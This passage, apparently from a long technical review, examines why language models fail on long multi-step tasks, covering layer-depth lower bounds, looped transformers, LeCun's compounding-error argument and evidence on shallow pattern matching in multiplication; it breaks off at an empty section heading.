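The attention patterns in the trained six-layer model closely matched the pointers in the construction, so the model had learned something like the doubling trick on its own. The setting was favorable, however, because each position had 128 numbers, more than there were tokens in the string, and training used fresh examples at every step. Doubling both the heads and the numbers per position helped about as much as adding one layer.

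### Why fewer layers probably won't do

Sanford and colleagues also argue that depth must grow at least logarithmically. They show that a large group of computers with small memories can simulate a transformer, using a constant number of rounds of messages per layer. A task that takes such a group many rounds must therefore take a transformer many layers.

The argument uses the task of telling one ring of k nodes from two separate rings of k/2 nodes. Computer scientists conjecture that this takes a number of rounds proportional to log k. Walking k/2 steps around a ring would distinguish the two cases, because the walk ends back at the start if there are two rings and on the far side if there is one. Each step takes two hops in the encoding, so the walk is a k-hop question. The encoding repeats the list of links k/2 times so that the next link is always earlier in the text.

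If the conjecture is true, any transformer that answers k-hop questions needs a number of layers at least proportional to log k, unless its width grows almost as fast as k. The bound covers chains up to about the square root of the prompt length. It doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so it doesn't give a minimum number of layers for any particular model. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to other problems, such as checking whether a network contains a loop, and shows that it holds even if the prompt includes many blank tokens, which give the model more room to compute but no more depth.

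So the case for limited depth now rests on three conjectures:

| Conjecture | Meaning | What follows for transformers |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 ≠ NC1 | Constant depth with majority gates is weaker than logarithmic depth with two-input gates | No fixed depth can follow five cups for every k |
| L ≠ NL | Guessing helps a program that has only logarithmic memory | No fixed depth can solve reachability or 2-SAT at every size |
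| One cycle versus two cycles | Computers with small memories need about log k rounds to tell one ring from two | The depth needed for k hops grows at least like log k, unless the model is very wide |

The first two were still unproved when *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) relied on them, and the third was unproved in 2024. Proving that a problem lies outside the uniform version of TC0 would also prove that these transformers can't solve it, as *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, some constant-depth circuit could follow the cups, but a transformer of reasonable size still might not be able to.

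### What the number of layers can explain

The doubling construction follows ten hops in six layers and a hundred hops in nine. A million-token prompt has room for fewer than 2²⁰ hops, so 22 layers can follow any chain in it. With 96 layers, the construction can follow 2⁹⁴ hops, or about 2 × 10²⁸, which is more than any prompt could hold.

Every fixed-depth transformer probably fails on long enough chains. But the large models that fail at ten hops, or a hundred, have dozens of layers, so a shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation. Even with enough layers, a model may not learn the doubling solution in training.

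The best defense of the limited-depth explanation is that doubling isn't always possible. Doubling works only if the model can compute the next hop at every position before it reaches the question. Chen, Peng and Wu designed the task behind their lower bound to prevent this, by revealing part of each step only in the last token. Facts stored in the weights cause a similar problem. In "the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer", nothing in the prompt links Robert, Jennifer's instructor, to his teacher. To compute that hop in advance, the model would need to store the teachers of all 500 people at once at the position of "teacher". A model that can't do this needs roughly one layer per hop. Even then, 96 layers should let it handle many more than the three or four hops at which large models already start to fail.

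The five cups allow doubling for a different reason. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, which is just as short to write down, so a model can merge neighbouring instructions into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) use this idea to show how a model can follow n instructions with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for up to 64 instructions, and 80 layers for up to 262,144. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) The same construction works for any task in which a machine with a fixed number of states reads a string one symbol at a time.

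To test how well this matches what models learn, they trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. For each depth, they recorded the longest chain on which the best model was still at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of that length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the construction. On the fitted line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 shuffles and 24 layers for about 313.

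Extra width helped much less than extra layers. Increasing a six-layer model's width from 128 to 1,024 numbers per position raised the length it could handle from roughly 9 shuffles to 30. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need about 2⁴⁹ numbers per position to match the 24-layer one. This is the best evidence that depth limits trained models in practice as well as in theory, although the limit on length rises exponentially as layers are added.

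Merrill and Sabharwal also show that, for a graph with n nodes, 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers can solve reachability, the first task on Peng and colleagues' list. By that formula, 32 layers can handle 128 nodes and 80 can handle 2.1 billion, a size they call practically unbounded. The second figure is hard to take seriously because the construction also needs n³ blank tokens in the prompt, which is about 2 million for 128 nodes and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

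Language models probably can't solve circuit evaluation or Horn-SAT even with logarithmic depth. If they could, every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm would also have an extremely fast parallel one, and few complexity theorists believe that.

### Models that reuse their layers

If depth has to grow with the chain, an obvious remedy is to run the same layers again when a question needs it. The proof that single-pass answers lie in TC0 doesn't cover a looped transformer whose number of loops grows with the input. The construction for the cups also works as a looped transformer, with one block of eight layers repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, followed by nine more layers.

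In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a very small looped model to decide whether a route leads from one node of a network to another. In training, the routes had one to five hops and the model ran for five to eight loops. In testing, a question with N hops needed N loops, and with one loop fewer, accuracy dropped to chance (50%). (This is a different Chen from the one cited for the lower bound for several layers.)

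Chen's model uses a mask that lets each node draw only on itself and its direct neighbours, so information can cross only one link per loop. Because this limit is built in, the result isn't strong evidence that every hop needs its own stage of computation. Without such a mask, the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal solves the same problem in about log₂ n loops.

Given enough loops, the looped model was perfect on routes of up to eight hops, three more than the longest routes in its training. An ordinary transformer with about four times as many parameters scored 77% at six hops and fell to chance by eight. At ten hops the looped model was at chance too, even with 20 loops, but widening it from 128 to 256 numbers per position raised its accuracy there to an average of 84%. No version that Chen tried could handle twelve hops.

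How Chen scored the model during training also mattered. When Chen scored the answer after every loop instead of only the last, the model got 65% to 69% of twelve-hop questions right after a single loop, when information could have crossed at most one link. The model was probably relying on clues such as how many links the starting node had, and it never learned to do ten hops.

On tasks without a mask, looping made less difference. A looped model trained on logical expressions nested up to 8 levels deep stayed above 90% accuracy at 14 levels. Another, trained on chains of up to five family relations described in shuffled sentences, scored about 66% at six and seven relations and was near chance by nine. Ordinary transformers with four to six times as many parameters did about as well on both tasks.

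Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied the harder case in which the facts are stored in the model's weights. Their first test used questions with only two hops, about facts that had never been part of a two-hop question in training. A model that ran the same four layers twice learned to combine such facts, but a model with eight separate layers never did, although both apply eight layers to each question.

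Kohli and colleagues attribute the difference to where a model stores its facts. An ordinary transformer looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones. If a fact has never served as a second hop in training, training does not require the later layers to store it. A looped model uses the same weights for both lookups, so any fact it has learned is available for either one. GPT-4o may have failed to combine two invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* because its later layers didn't contain the second fact.

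The experiment on longer chains used four-layer blocks and a world of 200 entities and 10 relations, and added the next length whenever the model reached 95% accuracy on the current one. Models that ran the block six times in training learned up to 13 hops, and those that ran it eight times learned up to 16. That is about two layers per hop. The number of hops showed no sign of doubling with each added layer, which is expected when the facts aren't in the prompt.

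Running more loops at test time then let some models handle more hops. To compare models fairly, Kohli and colleagues trained several on the same questions of up to 12 hops. With extra loops, the model trained with six loops reached 14 hops and the one trained with eight reached 19. Models trained with four or fewer loops gained nothing from extra ones.

The number of useful loops also had an upper limit. In every model, the correct answer's lead over the runner-up grew with each loop, peaked and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so accuracy dropped on those first when the model ran for too many loops. Even the most robust model, which had trained with a varying number of loops, stopped improving after about 15.

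A looped model therefore needs a rule for when to stop, which has been difficult to design. Chen tested an older design, the Universal Transformer, which learns its own stopping rule but is penalized in training for every extra loop. It used about 4.5 loops for routes of eight to twelve hops, and its accuracy was no better than chance on any of them. Kohli and colleagues had more success with a fixed rule. When they stopped as soon as the prediction no longer changed, many runs ended too early because the model's confidence was often still low. They got better results by also requiring high confidence.

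## The case that small errors multiply

A model that writes out every step doesn't run short of layers, but it can still get a step wrong. The compounding-errors account explains the loss of accuracy using only the rate at which steps fail.

The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If any token leads out of the smaller tree with probability e, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

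P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concludes that autoregressive models, which write one token after another based on the text so far, "are doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His proposed redesign predicts the results of possible actions and searches for a sequence that meets its objective.

His slide gives no value for e, the chance of an error at each token, but how fast accuracy falls depends on it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses 1% as an example, which makes a 200-token answer wrong about 87% of the time. A model with that error rate could hardly ever write a correct page. For an even chance of getting 10,000 tokens right, e has to be about 0.007%. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point out that the argument is older than language models. Researchers made it in 2006 and 2010 about programs that learn to produce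 sequences or to imitate an expert.

LeCun counts tokens, but the length of a chain is the number of operations, or steps, in it. If a step takes 20 tokens and each token has a 0.05% chance of leading off course, the step succeeds 99% of the time. The same formula works for steps, with step accuracy p in place of 1 − e.

### How far a given step accuracy reaches

If any mistake ruins the answer, the horizon length H is the chain length k at which pᵏ falls to some chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

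H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. For a level of 50%:

| Step accuracy | Chance of 100 correct steps | Horizon length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,932 |

When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the horizon H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use this to draw a much more hopeful conclusion than LeCun does. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps. A model can keep doubling its horizon by going from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% and so on, although these shrinking gains make progress look as if it is running out. They suggest this explains how the tasks AI can complete were getting exponentially longer in 2025 even as scores on short tests levelled off.

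Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given accuracy. A defender of LeCun, quoted in the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, presents this as bad news because the length only doubles, but it can also be correctly described as good news. At any fixed error rate, accuracy approaches zero as tasks get longer, but a model can reach any given length if its error rate can keep falling. The 50% horizon, the length at which a model succeeds half the time, is also a lenient standard. With 99% accuracy per step, a user who needs nine in ten answers to be right can only ask for 10 steps.

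### Errors side by side and errors in sequence

Dziri and colleagues proved two versions of the argument for composed tasks. Their Proposition 4.1 covers operations that don't depend on each other and whose results the model combines at the end. To work out 4,829 × 637, for example, one multiplies 4,829 by 7, by 3 and by 6, then shifts the results and adds them up. Suppose there are m such operations, each fails independently with probability ε, and the model always does the final combination correctly. If c is the largest probability that a wrong set of results still combines to the right answer, then

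P(correct) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵐ + c(1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ)

The first term is the chance that every operation succeeds, and the second allows for mistakes that cancel out. As m grows, accuracy therefore falls exponentially toward a limit of at most c, or toward zero if such cancellations become exponentially rarer.

Dziri and colleagues apply this to multiplication, where the independence assumption is doubtful. Each smaller product multiplies 4,829 by a single digit, so there are only ten different products however long the other number is. A model that has learned all ten can get them right at any length, while one that always gets 4,829 × 7 wrong will fail whenever the other number contains a 7. That error doesn't affect its answers for numbers without a 7. Dziri and colleagues conclude that a model with even one such gap almost always fails once the other number is long enough. This follows only if errors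 occur independently at each step, as they might when the model picks out the wrong digit to multiply.

Proposition 4.2 is about the case where each operation works on the result of the last. Let sₖ be the probability that the value after k steps is correct. There are two ways for that to happen. Either the previous value was correct and the step succeeded, or the previous value was wrong and the step landed on the correct value anyway, which has probability at most c. So

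sₖ ≤ (1 − ε)sₖ₋₁ + c(1 − sₖ₋₁) = (1 − ε − c)sₖ₋₁ + c

If sₖ₋₁ equals c/(c + ε), the right-hand side is also c/(c + ε), so the bound stays there. From any other starting point, the gap between the bound and c/(c + ε) shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε − c at every step, provided ε + c is less than 1. Since s₁ = 1 − ε,

sₖ ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − ε − c/(c + ε))

The probability of success falls exponentially, but toward c/(c + ε) instead of zero. (In their main text, Dziri and colleagues write that the probability of *error* decreases, and they leave out the first term. The formula in their appendix is correct.)

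With an error rate of 1% per step, the bound works out as follows:

| Chance of recovery per step (c) | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

If recovery is as likely as error, accuracy levels off at 50% as the chain grows. With a 10% chance of recovery, it is still 91% after a million steps. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if the chance of recovery, c, is much smaller than the chance of error, ε.

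Dziri and colleagues think models rarely recover from an error, because they count only recovery by chance. Someone who mistakes John for his brother will still name the right mother, but such coincidences are rare in the tasks they tested. A running total that is off by seven stays wrong until another mistake happens to cancel the error.

In the proof, each step receives only the latest value, so the chain can recover from an error only by luck. A language model that writes out its work can also see the question and all its earlier steps, and it can redo a step. Dziri and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many valid solutions by sorting the model's possible outputs into valid and invalid states. The ceiling is still c/(c + ε), but c now includes deliberate corrections, so the rarity of lucky recoveries no longer shows that c is small.

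### Which assumptions the formula needs

In the post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Stanford researcher Miranda (2026) lists three assumptions behind LeCun's formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. By September 2025 his slides included the words "assuming independence of errors", the trade publication PPC Land reported.

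He may have conceded too much, because the argument doesn't require errors to be independent. The probability of a flawless chain is always the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Bachmann and Nagarajan define the error rate this way, so their formula holds however the errors are related.

Dependence does matter when the calculation uses an average error rate. Suppose a model has 99.9% step accuracy on half the questions and 98.1% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, which predicts that 0.7% of 500-step chains will be flawless. The model would actually complete about 61% of chains on the easier questions and almost none on the harder ones without an error, or 30% overall.

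*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) defends the formula with the mistaken argument that dependence can only make things worse, since one error makes the next step harder. The chain has already failed at the first error, so nothing after it can make a flawless run less likely. If errors cluster while their average rate stays the same, flawless runs become more common.

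Errors that breed more errors do make recovery harder, though. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model of this in which the error rate at step t is

qₜ ≈ q(1 + b)ᵗ⁻¹

where q is the error rate after a flawless start and b measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps. If q is 1% and b is 0.05, the error rate reaches about 11% by step 50. These numbers are only an illustration, since the paper doesn't fit the model to data. Sinha and colleagues have measured an effect of this kind in long runs.

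The error rate may also change along a chain for other reasons. If it rises, accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) models this faster fall by linking the correctness of each position to that of every other. Without those links, the model reduces to the ordinary exponential. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) instead assumes that small inaccuracies in attention add up until they cross a threshold, which produces a curve different from both.

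None of this helps a model whose error rate stays above some minimum. If each step fails with probability at least ε when all earlier steps were correct, the chance of getting k steps right in a row is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, even if the error rate varies from step to step. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves a more general version, in which harmless differences such as paraphrases don't count as errors and the chance of an acceptable text still falls at least exponentially with length.

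Majumdar has to assume the minimum error rate, and justifies it by the ambiguity of the task. That makes sense for a poem, where the prompt doesn't determine the next line, but not for a composed task, which has one correct answer. Majumdar's own classification puts arithmetic among the tasks that the input fully determines. Any minimum for those tasks would have to come from the model, and the algebra doesn't establish whether training can lower the error rate indefinitely or only to some limit.

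### If only a few tokens matter

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that LeCun's formula treats all tokens alike. Most tokens in a text follow easily from grammar and from what the text has already established. By one measure they cite, only about 9% depend on distant context. They call these the key tokens and give them a separate error rate. With m key tokens in a text of n tokens,

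P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵐ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the model never gets the others wrong. The answer is then correct 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, the answer would be correct 0.004% of the time.

Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that m grows more slowly than n. If it grows like the logarithm of n, accuracy falls only as a power of n. If it grows like the square root, accuracy falls faster, but still more slowly than exponentially. If it stops growing, accuracy levels off, as long as errors on the remaining tokens become rare fast enough.

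The evidence they cite doesn't establish this. If 9% of tokens are key tokens at every length, the number of key tokens, m, grows in proportion to the length, n, and the decay is still exponential, though about eleven times slower. They acknowledge that nobody has measured m and both error rates on the same benchmark, and they leave the connection to reasoning steps for future work.

For composed tasks, accuracy still seems to fall exponentially with the length of the chain, even if only the key tokens count. A model that writes out a chain of k operations has to get at least one key token right for each operation, namely the result, so the number of key tokens grows at least as fast as the chain.

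### Whether a model can undo a wrong step

The argument is weakest on recovery from errors. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still assumes that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". This is true in the narrow sense that a standard model can't delete what it has written, but it can write "that's wrong, the total is 54" and continue from 54.

Models that reason in writing sometimes correct a wrong intermediate answer, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. The writer Gwern raised this objection in 2023, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. Majumdar's theorem excludes this possibility by assuming that later tokens never bring a text closer to the correct one. That assumption is reasonable if every line is graded, but much less so if only the final answer matters.

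If we define LeCun's tree as every text that ends in the right answer, then by definition a model that leaves it can never return. But the tree then includes texts in which the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, so e is no longer the rate at which the model makes mistakes. A model that checks its work might leave the tree only when it commits to a wrong final answer, and there is no reason to expect e to be the same at every token.

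The LeCun defender quoted on LessWrong argues more convincingly that models won't have learned how to recover from their errors. When ChatGPT analyses a chess game, it may write that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't make that kind of mistake, so a model trained on them continues as if the statement were true, and its analysis moves further from the real position. Teaching it to recover would take an enormous collection of model errors with corrections, which the defender doubts will ever exist.

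The post's author agrees that corrections for small deviations would be enough, since the deviations would then never grow into large ones, but finds even a collection of those dauntingly large. The author speculates that a model might learn how people think from a fairly small amount of text, because human language is rich enough to describe thought itself. Developers now also train models on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers. A model that catches its own mistake and reaches the correct answer earns a reward, so people don't have to write all the corrections by hand.

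A model can also recover from errors with outside help. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest running the model inside a program that checks each step and backtracks when it finds an error. They see compounding errors as a failure to carry out a plan that the model may have learned perfectly well, and worry more that training sometimes doesn't produce an accurate predictor. Majumdar also proves that a perfect checker that repairs the text along the way reduces the extra errors caused by earlier ones. Such a checker is easier to build for code, where many mistakes show up close to where they occur, than for poetry.

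In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs", so he doesn't count them as counterexamples. This answer protects the original claim by narrowing it, but it doesn't cover a model that corrects itself within a single chain of thought, because that model has no separate network and still writes one token after another.

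Miranda thinks the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker. The post, from May 2026, describes a model as switching between being on track and off track, with some chance c of getting back on track at each step. Dziri and colleagues used essentially the same description for tasks with many valid solutions, so the disagreement is about the size of c. Miranda proposes testing whether this description or LeCun's formula better fits how success changes with length when a checker such as Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects the output. The post reports no results.

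## The case that models match short patterns instead of learning the procedure

The compounding-errors account assumes that a model has learned the right procedure, but on the shallow-learning account, it has only learned to match familiar fragments of problems. Researchers were looking for this weakness in neural networks years before ChatGPT existed.

### Three early tests

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network must translate into actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, and "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. They tested recurrent networks, which dominated machine translation at the time. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. They also trained networks on all the commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them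 on those that take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right, even though every word in the test commands had appeared in training.

Longer answers only partly explain that score. The networks also had trouble knowing when to stop, since telling the best one how long each answer should be raised its score to 60.2%. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that the test also uses a combination of words missing from training. "Jump around right thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so no command of this kind appears in training, yet about 80% of the test commands contain one.

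*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a cleaner test of models including a transformer. Each model has to apply nested editing instructions to strings of symbols. For example, "append swap F G H, repeat I J" should give H G F I J I J. Training problems had up to eight instructions and test problems had nine to 35. The transformer scored 50%, compared with 92% when the training and test problems came from the same mix of lengths. A transformer that had seen some long problems in training beat this one at every number of instructions, so the drop was not only due to longer problems being harder.

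In another test from the same paper, the training data left out four pairs of neighbouring instructions, such as "swap repeat". Accuracy on problems that contained those pairs was 72%. One possible explanation is that the transformer learns common pairs as single instructions, which would be a small-scale example of shallow learning.

Press and colleagues (2022) asked models from the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts, along with the two single questions that make up each one. The compositionality gap is how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it answers both single questions correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. The gap was 72% for a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters, 39% for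 one with 405 billion, 49% for GPT-4o, and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers.

### Three tasks at growing sizes

Dziri and colleagues made the fullest case that models match short patterns instead of learning the procedure. They tested models on three tasks, the first of which was long multiplication. The second was logic grid puzzles, in which the model uses clues to work out who lives in each house and what they own. One clue might be that the Camry owner lives immediately to the left of the Ford owner. In the third task, the model gets a list of whole numbers between −5 and 5 and must pick the numbers with the highest total without picking any two that are next to each other in the list. For 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5.

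The usual way to solve the third task is dynamic programming, which works through the list from right to left. If aᵢ is the i-th number and tᵢ is the best total available from that point on, then

tᵢ = max(tᵢ₊₁, aᵢ + tᵢ₊₂, 0)

In the example, the totals from right to left are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. Each total depends on the two calculated before it, so a longer list means a longer chain of steps.

GPT-4 got 59% of 3-by-3-digit products right with no examples in the prompt. With a few examples it got 56%, and its accuracy fell to 18% for 4-by-3 digits, 3% for 4-by-4 and 0% for 5-by-5. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) reports 4% for 4-by-4 in a similar test. ChatGPT solved 80% of the puzzles with two houses and two attributes, and none with three of each.

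Dziri and colleagues gave GPT-3 extra training on each task to test whether the models had failed from too little practice. They used about 1.8 million products of up to 3-by-3 and 4-by-2 digits, 142,000 lists of up to five numbers, and 41,000 puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same happened when they split the problems by the depth or width of the computation graph instead of by size.

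Training on solutions with every operation written out didn't help with larger problems either. Dziri and colleagues also tried giving each digit its own token when they trained GPT-2 XL, an older model, on 90 million multiplication problems, but it still failed at multiplying two 3-digit numbers.

They also tested for grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. They trained GPT-3 on multiplication problems for 60 passes through examples without written steps and 40 passes through examples with them, at a total cost of $90,000. Accuracy on larger problems never improved. This is weak evidence against grokking, because the small networks in the original grokking experiments trained for thousands of passes.

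### Signs of pattern matching

On 5-by-5-digit products, GPT-4 got the first digit and the last digit right essentially every time, and the first two digits 98% of the time. It almost never got the whole product right. Dziri and colleagues had predicted which digits would be easy from their relative information gain,

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known. The last digits of the two inputs fully determine the last digit of the product, so the gain is 1. The first digits of the inputs supply about 79% of the information about the first digit of the product.

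They take this as a sign that models map a few input digits directly to an output digit. That inference seems right for the first digit, which a model can estimate without doing the full multiplication. It fails for the last digit, because the schoolbook method also computes that digit from only the last digits of the two numbers.

"Faith and Fate" also measures how often the steps in GPT-3's written solutions had appeared in its training data, counting a match only if everything leading up to the step was the same too. For both multiplication and the list task, the steps behind correct answers had appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. However, the training data contain only correct steps, so a step that depends on a mistake can't match them. The steps behind wrong answers would therefore match less often even if the model had learned the procedure and made a single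 mistake.

To see where solutions went wrong, Dziri and colleagues gave every value in the written steps one of four labels. They can be illustrated with 7 × 49:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | The value and everything before it are right | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| Local error | Right inputs, wrong operation | 7 × 9 = 64 |
| Propagation error | Wrong inputs, right operation | Splitting 64 into 6 and 4 |
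| Restoration error | Right value from a wrong operation | Joining 3, 4 and 4 into 343 |

Nearly all values close to the inputs were fully correct, but the share of fully correct values fell toward zero deeper in the computation graph. Errors carried forward from earlier steps usually outnumbered errors made within a step. Dziri and colleagues conclude that models can do single steps but fail to plan and combine them.

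Lower accuracy on longer problems doesn't show that a model is matching short patterns, because a model that had learned the procedure but occasionally slipped would lose accuracy too. One wrong carry near the start can spoil every later step that depends on it, and the chance of at least one slip grows with the number of steps. A 5-by-5-digit product takes 25 single-digit multiplications before any adding. If errors are independent, a model that gets each multiplication right 95% of the time gets all 25 right only 28% of the time.

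Another result in their appendix is much harder to explain by slips. They trained one version of GPT-3 on written solutions for products of up to 3-by-2 digits, which it mastered. A 4-by-1-digit product takes four single-digit multiplications instead of six, yet the model's answers to these had the right number of digits only 12% of the time. If it had learned the schoolbook method and sometimes slipped, it should have made fewer errors on them than on 3-by-2-digit products.

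Dziri and colleagues also report that 82.3% of the model's correct answers to 4-by-2-digit multiplications had at least one error in the steps. The model's training on written solutions hadn't included products of this size. They suggest that the model had memorised many products from its original training data, which would have included the answers more often than the working. That may be true, but they also counted any value outside their reference graph as wrong, so a valid solution by another route could have counted as an error. The figure also covers only the correct answers, which made up at most 54% of the total because the other 46% had the wrong number of digits.

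### Small models that learned long multiplication

A year later, a much smaller model learned to multiply 9-digit numbers without writing any steps. Deng and colleagues started with GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters, and trained it to write out every step. Then, in a method they call stepwise internalization, they removed the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training until only the question and the answer remained.

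| Digits | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 × 9 | 0% | 99% |

The model can't have memorised these products, because its 808,000 training examples cover only about one in a trillion of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of 9-digit numbers. The results show that a modest transformer can multiply long numbers in one pass. But the test numbers always had as many digits as the training numbers, so the results don't contradict the finding by Dziri and colleagues that the skill fails to carry over to larger sizes.

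Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, repeated the experiment with an even smaller model to find out what it learns. Suppose the digits of the two numbers are a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, starting from the units. To get digit k of the product, the model needs the running sum

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁, summed over all i + j = k

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column. The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408.

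A model with two layers and four heads per layer learned to multiply two 4-digit numbers perfectly when Bai and colleagues gradually removed the intermediate steps from its training data. Each head in the first layer picks out a pair of digits, and the model stores their product at an earlier token. When the model writes each digit of the answer, the second layer collects the stored products that belong to that digit's column.

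The same two-layer model got less than 1% of products right when it trained on answers alone, and a 12-layer model did no better. Both still got about 80% of individual digits right. They learned the digits at the two ends of the answer first and never learned the four in the middle, which combine the most information. When Bai and colleagues also trained the two-layer model to predict the running sum ĉₖ at each digit, its accuracy rose to 99% without any written steps.

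So two layers are enough, but ordinary training gets stuck on a partial solution. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites trouble with middle digits as evidence of superficial pattern matching, but Bai and colleagues give a more specific cause. How badly training gets stuck depends on its scale. Deng and colleagues used ten times as many examples and reached 29% accuracy by training on answers alone. They also list MathGLM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% without writing steps.

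*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing numbers as a line of digits. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each operation needs only nearby cells, and a network with only 321 parameters can multiply. However, arranging the digits this way already completes much of the calculation.

Writing out steps helps only if no single step is too big. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that correctly wrote the partial products for multiplications like 983 × 43, but then had to add up to nine of them in one step and never got a whole multi-digit product right. The paper attributes this to the number of layers, which is doubtful now that a two-layer model can do similar sums. The obvious next thing to try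 is training the model to do the addition in smaller steps.

Models' mistakes also suggest that they calculate at least part of the answer. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small models on 16,991 products. When small Qwen models got a digit near the right-hand end wrong, the wrong digit was usually still odd or even as it should have been. Wrong digits further left were more often off by one, as if the model had missed a carry. Recalling the wrong memorised fragment wouldn't obviously produce either pattern. The two-layer model from Bai and colleagues also keeps odd and even digits apart internally.

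Commercial models have improved at multiplication, mostly by writing out their reasoning. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Deng said that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while o1, an early model that reasons in writing, struggled beyond nine digits. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without written reasoning, most models now get over 90% of 3-digit products right, but even the leading ones still can't reliably multiply 5-digit numbers. That is a gain of only about one digit since GPT-4. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models reasoning in writing used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

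### Two known facts that the model doesn't combine

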